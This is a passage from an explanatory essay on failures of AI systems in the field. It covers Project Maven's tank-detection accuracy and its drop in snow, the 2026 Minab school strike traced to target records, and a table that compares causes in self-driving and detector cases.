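The Pentagon announced Project Maven in 2017 to find militarily useful information in images and other data. Early versions performed poorly. In the Bloomberg podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project*, a reporter says an expert who had helped test these versions told her that the developers lacked labelled data and had no collection of tank and weapon images comparable to the pictures of cats and traffic lights that people label online.

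Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave the US military its first chance to see how Maven would work in a conventional war, according to the Kyiv Independent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. These figures are now historical, since Maven's developers were supposed to retrain it constantly.

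Even for 2024, these figures are incomplete. If 60% is the share of tanks that Maven found, it excludes false alarms, so a program that labelled every object a tank would score 100%. The comparison with soldiers also leaves out speed, which matters when there are more images than people can examine.

Maven's drop in performance in snow resembles the tank story because both involve tanks and weather. The drop shows that Maven was sensitive to conditions, but not that it used a weather shortcut, which would mean relying on a link between tanks and some kind of weather or ground in its training images. Snow can cover a tank, blur its outline and reduce its contrast with the ground, so a program that looked only at the tank would also do worse.

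The kinds of mistakes Maven made could help distinguish the two explanations. If it had learned to associate tanks with bare ground, it should have missed tanks in snow and also reported tanks in empty fields. If snow merely made the tanks hard to see, we would not expect extra false alarms on bare ground. It would also help to know how much worse soldiers did with the same snowy images. A direct test would change only the ground around each tank.

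### The school in Minab

People may be quick to blame AI for a military error when they know the military uses it. Accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, point to the records used to choose the target and have not established what part AI played, if any.

A faulty record is a different problem from a classifier's shortcut. Suppose a database still lists a building as military after it has become a school. Even if a classifier correctly identified every building, vehicle and road in the latest photographs, planners who trusted the database would still choose the wrong target. Training the classifier on more varied pictures would not help. Someone would have to correct the record or check it against recent evidence before the strike.

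AI could still contribute to such an error. A program might recommend a target from an old record without checking its date, or recommend targets so quickly that people have less time to check each one. A classifier's mistake might also have created the record. To establish any of these, investigators would need to know where the record came from, what the software recommended, and what people checked before they approved the strike.

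### Causes and rates

| Case | Best-supported cause | Evidence of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car | Tracking and braking rules that engineers chose, with a distracted operator and weak oversight | Inconclusive, because it is unclear why the software didn't recognise a pedestrian |
| Autopilot and emergency vehicles | A poor proxy for the driver's attention | None, though the reason Autopilot didn't stop is unknown |
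| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | Suspected failure to detect a distribution shift and warn the driver | None |
| Air Force missile detector | Distribution shift, made worse by misplaced confidence | Possible but untested |
| Maven in snow | Sensitivity to conditions | Possible but untested |
| School in Minab | Reported problem with target records | None |

The table contains no confirmed case of a shortcut. This doesn't show that shortcuts are rare in the field, because few of these inquiries included a test that could have found one. The records did reveal chains of causes. In Tempe, the woman might have lived if the software had kept her past positions, if Volvo's emergency braking had been on, or if the operator had been watching the road. A laboratory test of the pedestrian classifier would not have revealed that the braking was off or that the operator wasn't watching.

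Calculating a crash rate requires a count of all the crashes and a measure of how much people used the system, and NHTSA found that even Tesla lacked a complete count. Tesla received automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal could also stop a report from getting through. The 16 crashes at emergency scenes therefore can't show whether drivers using Autopilot hit stopped vehicles more often than other drivers on the same roads. To find out, NHTSA would also need to know how many such scenes each group had passed safely.
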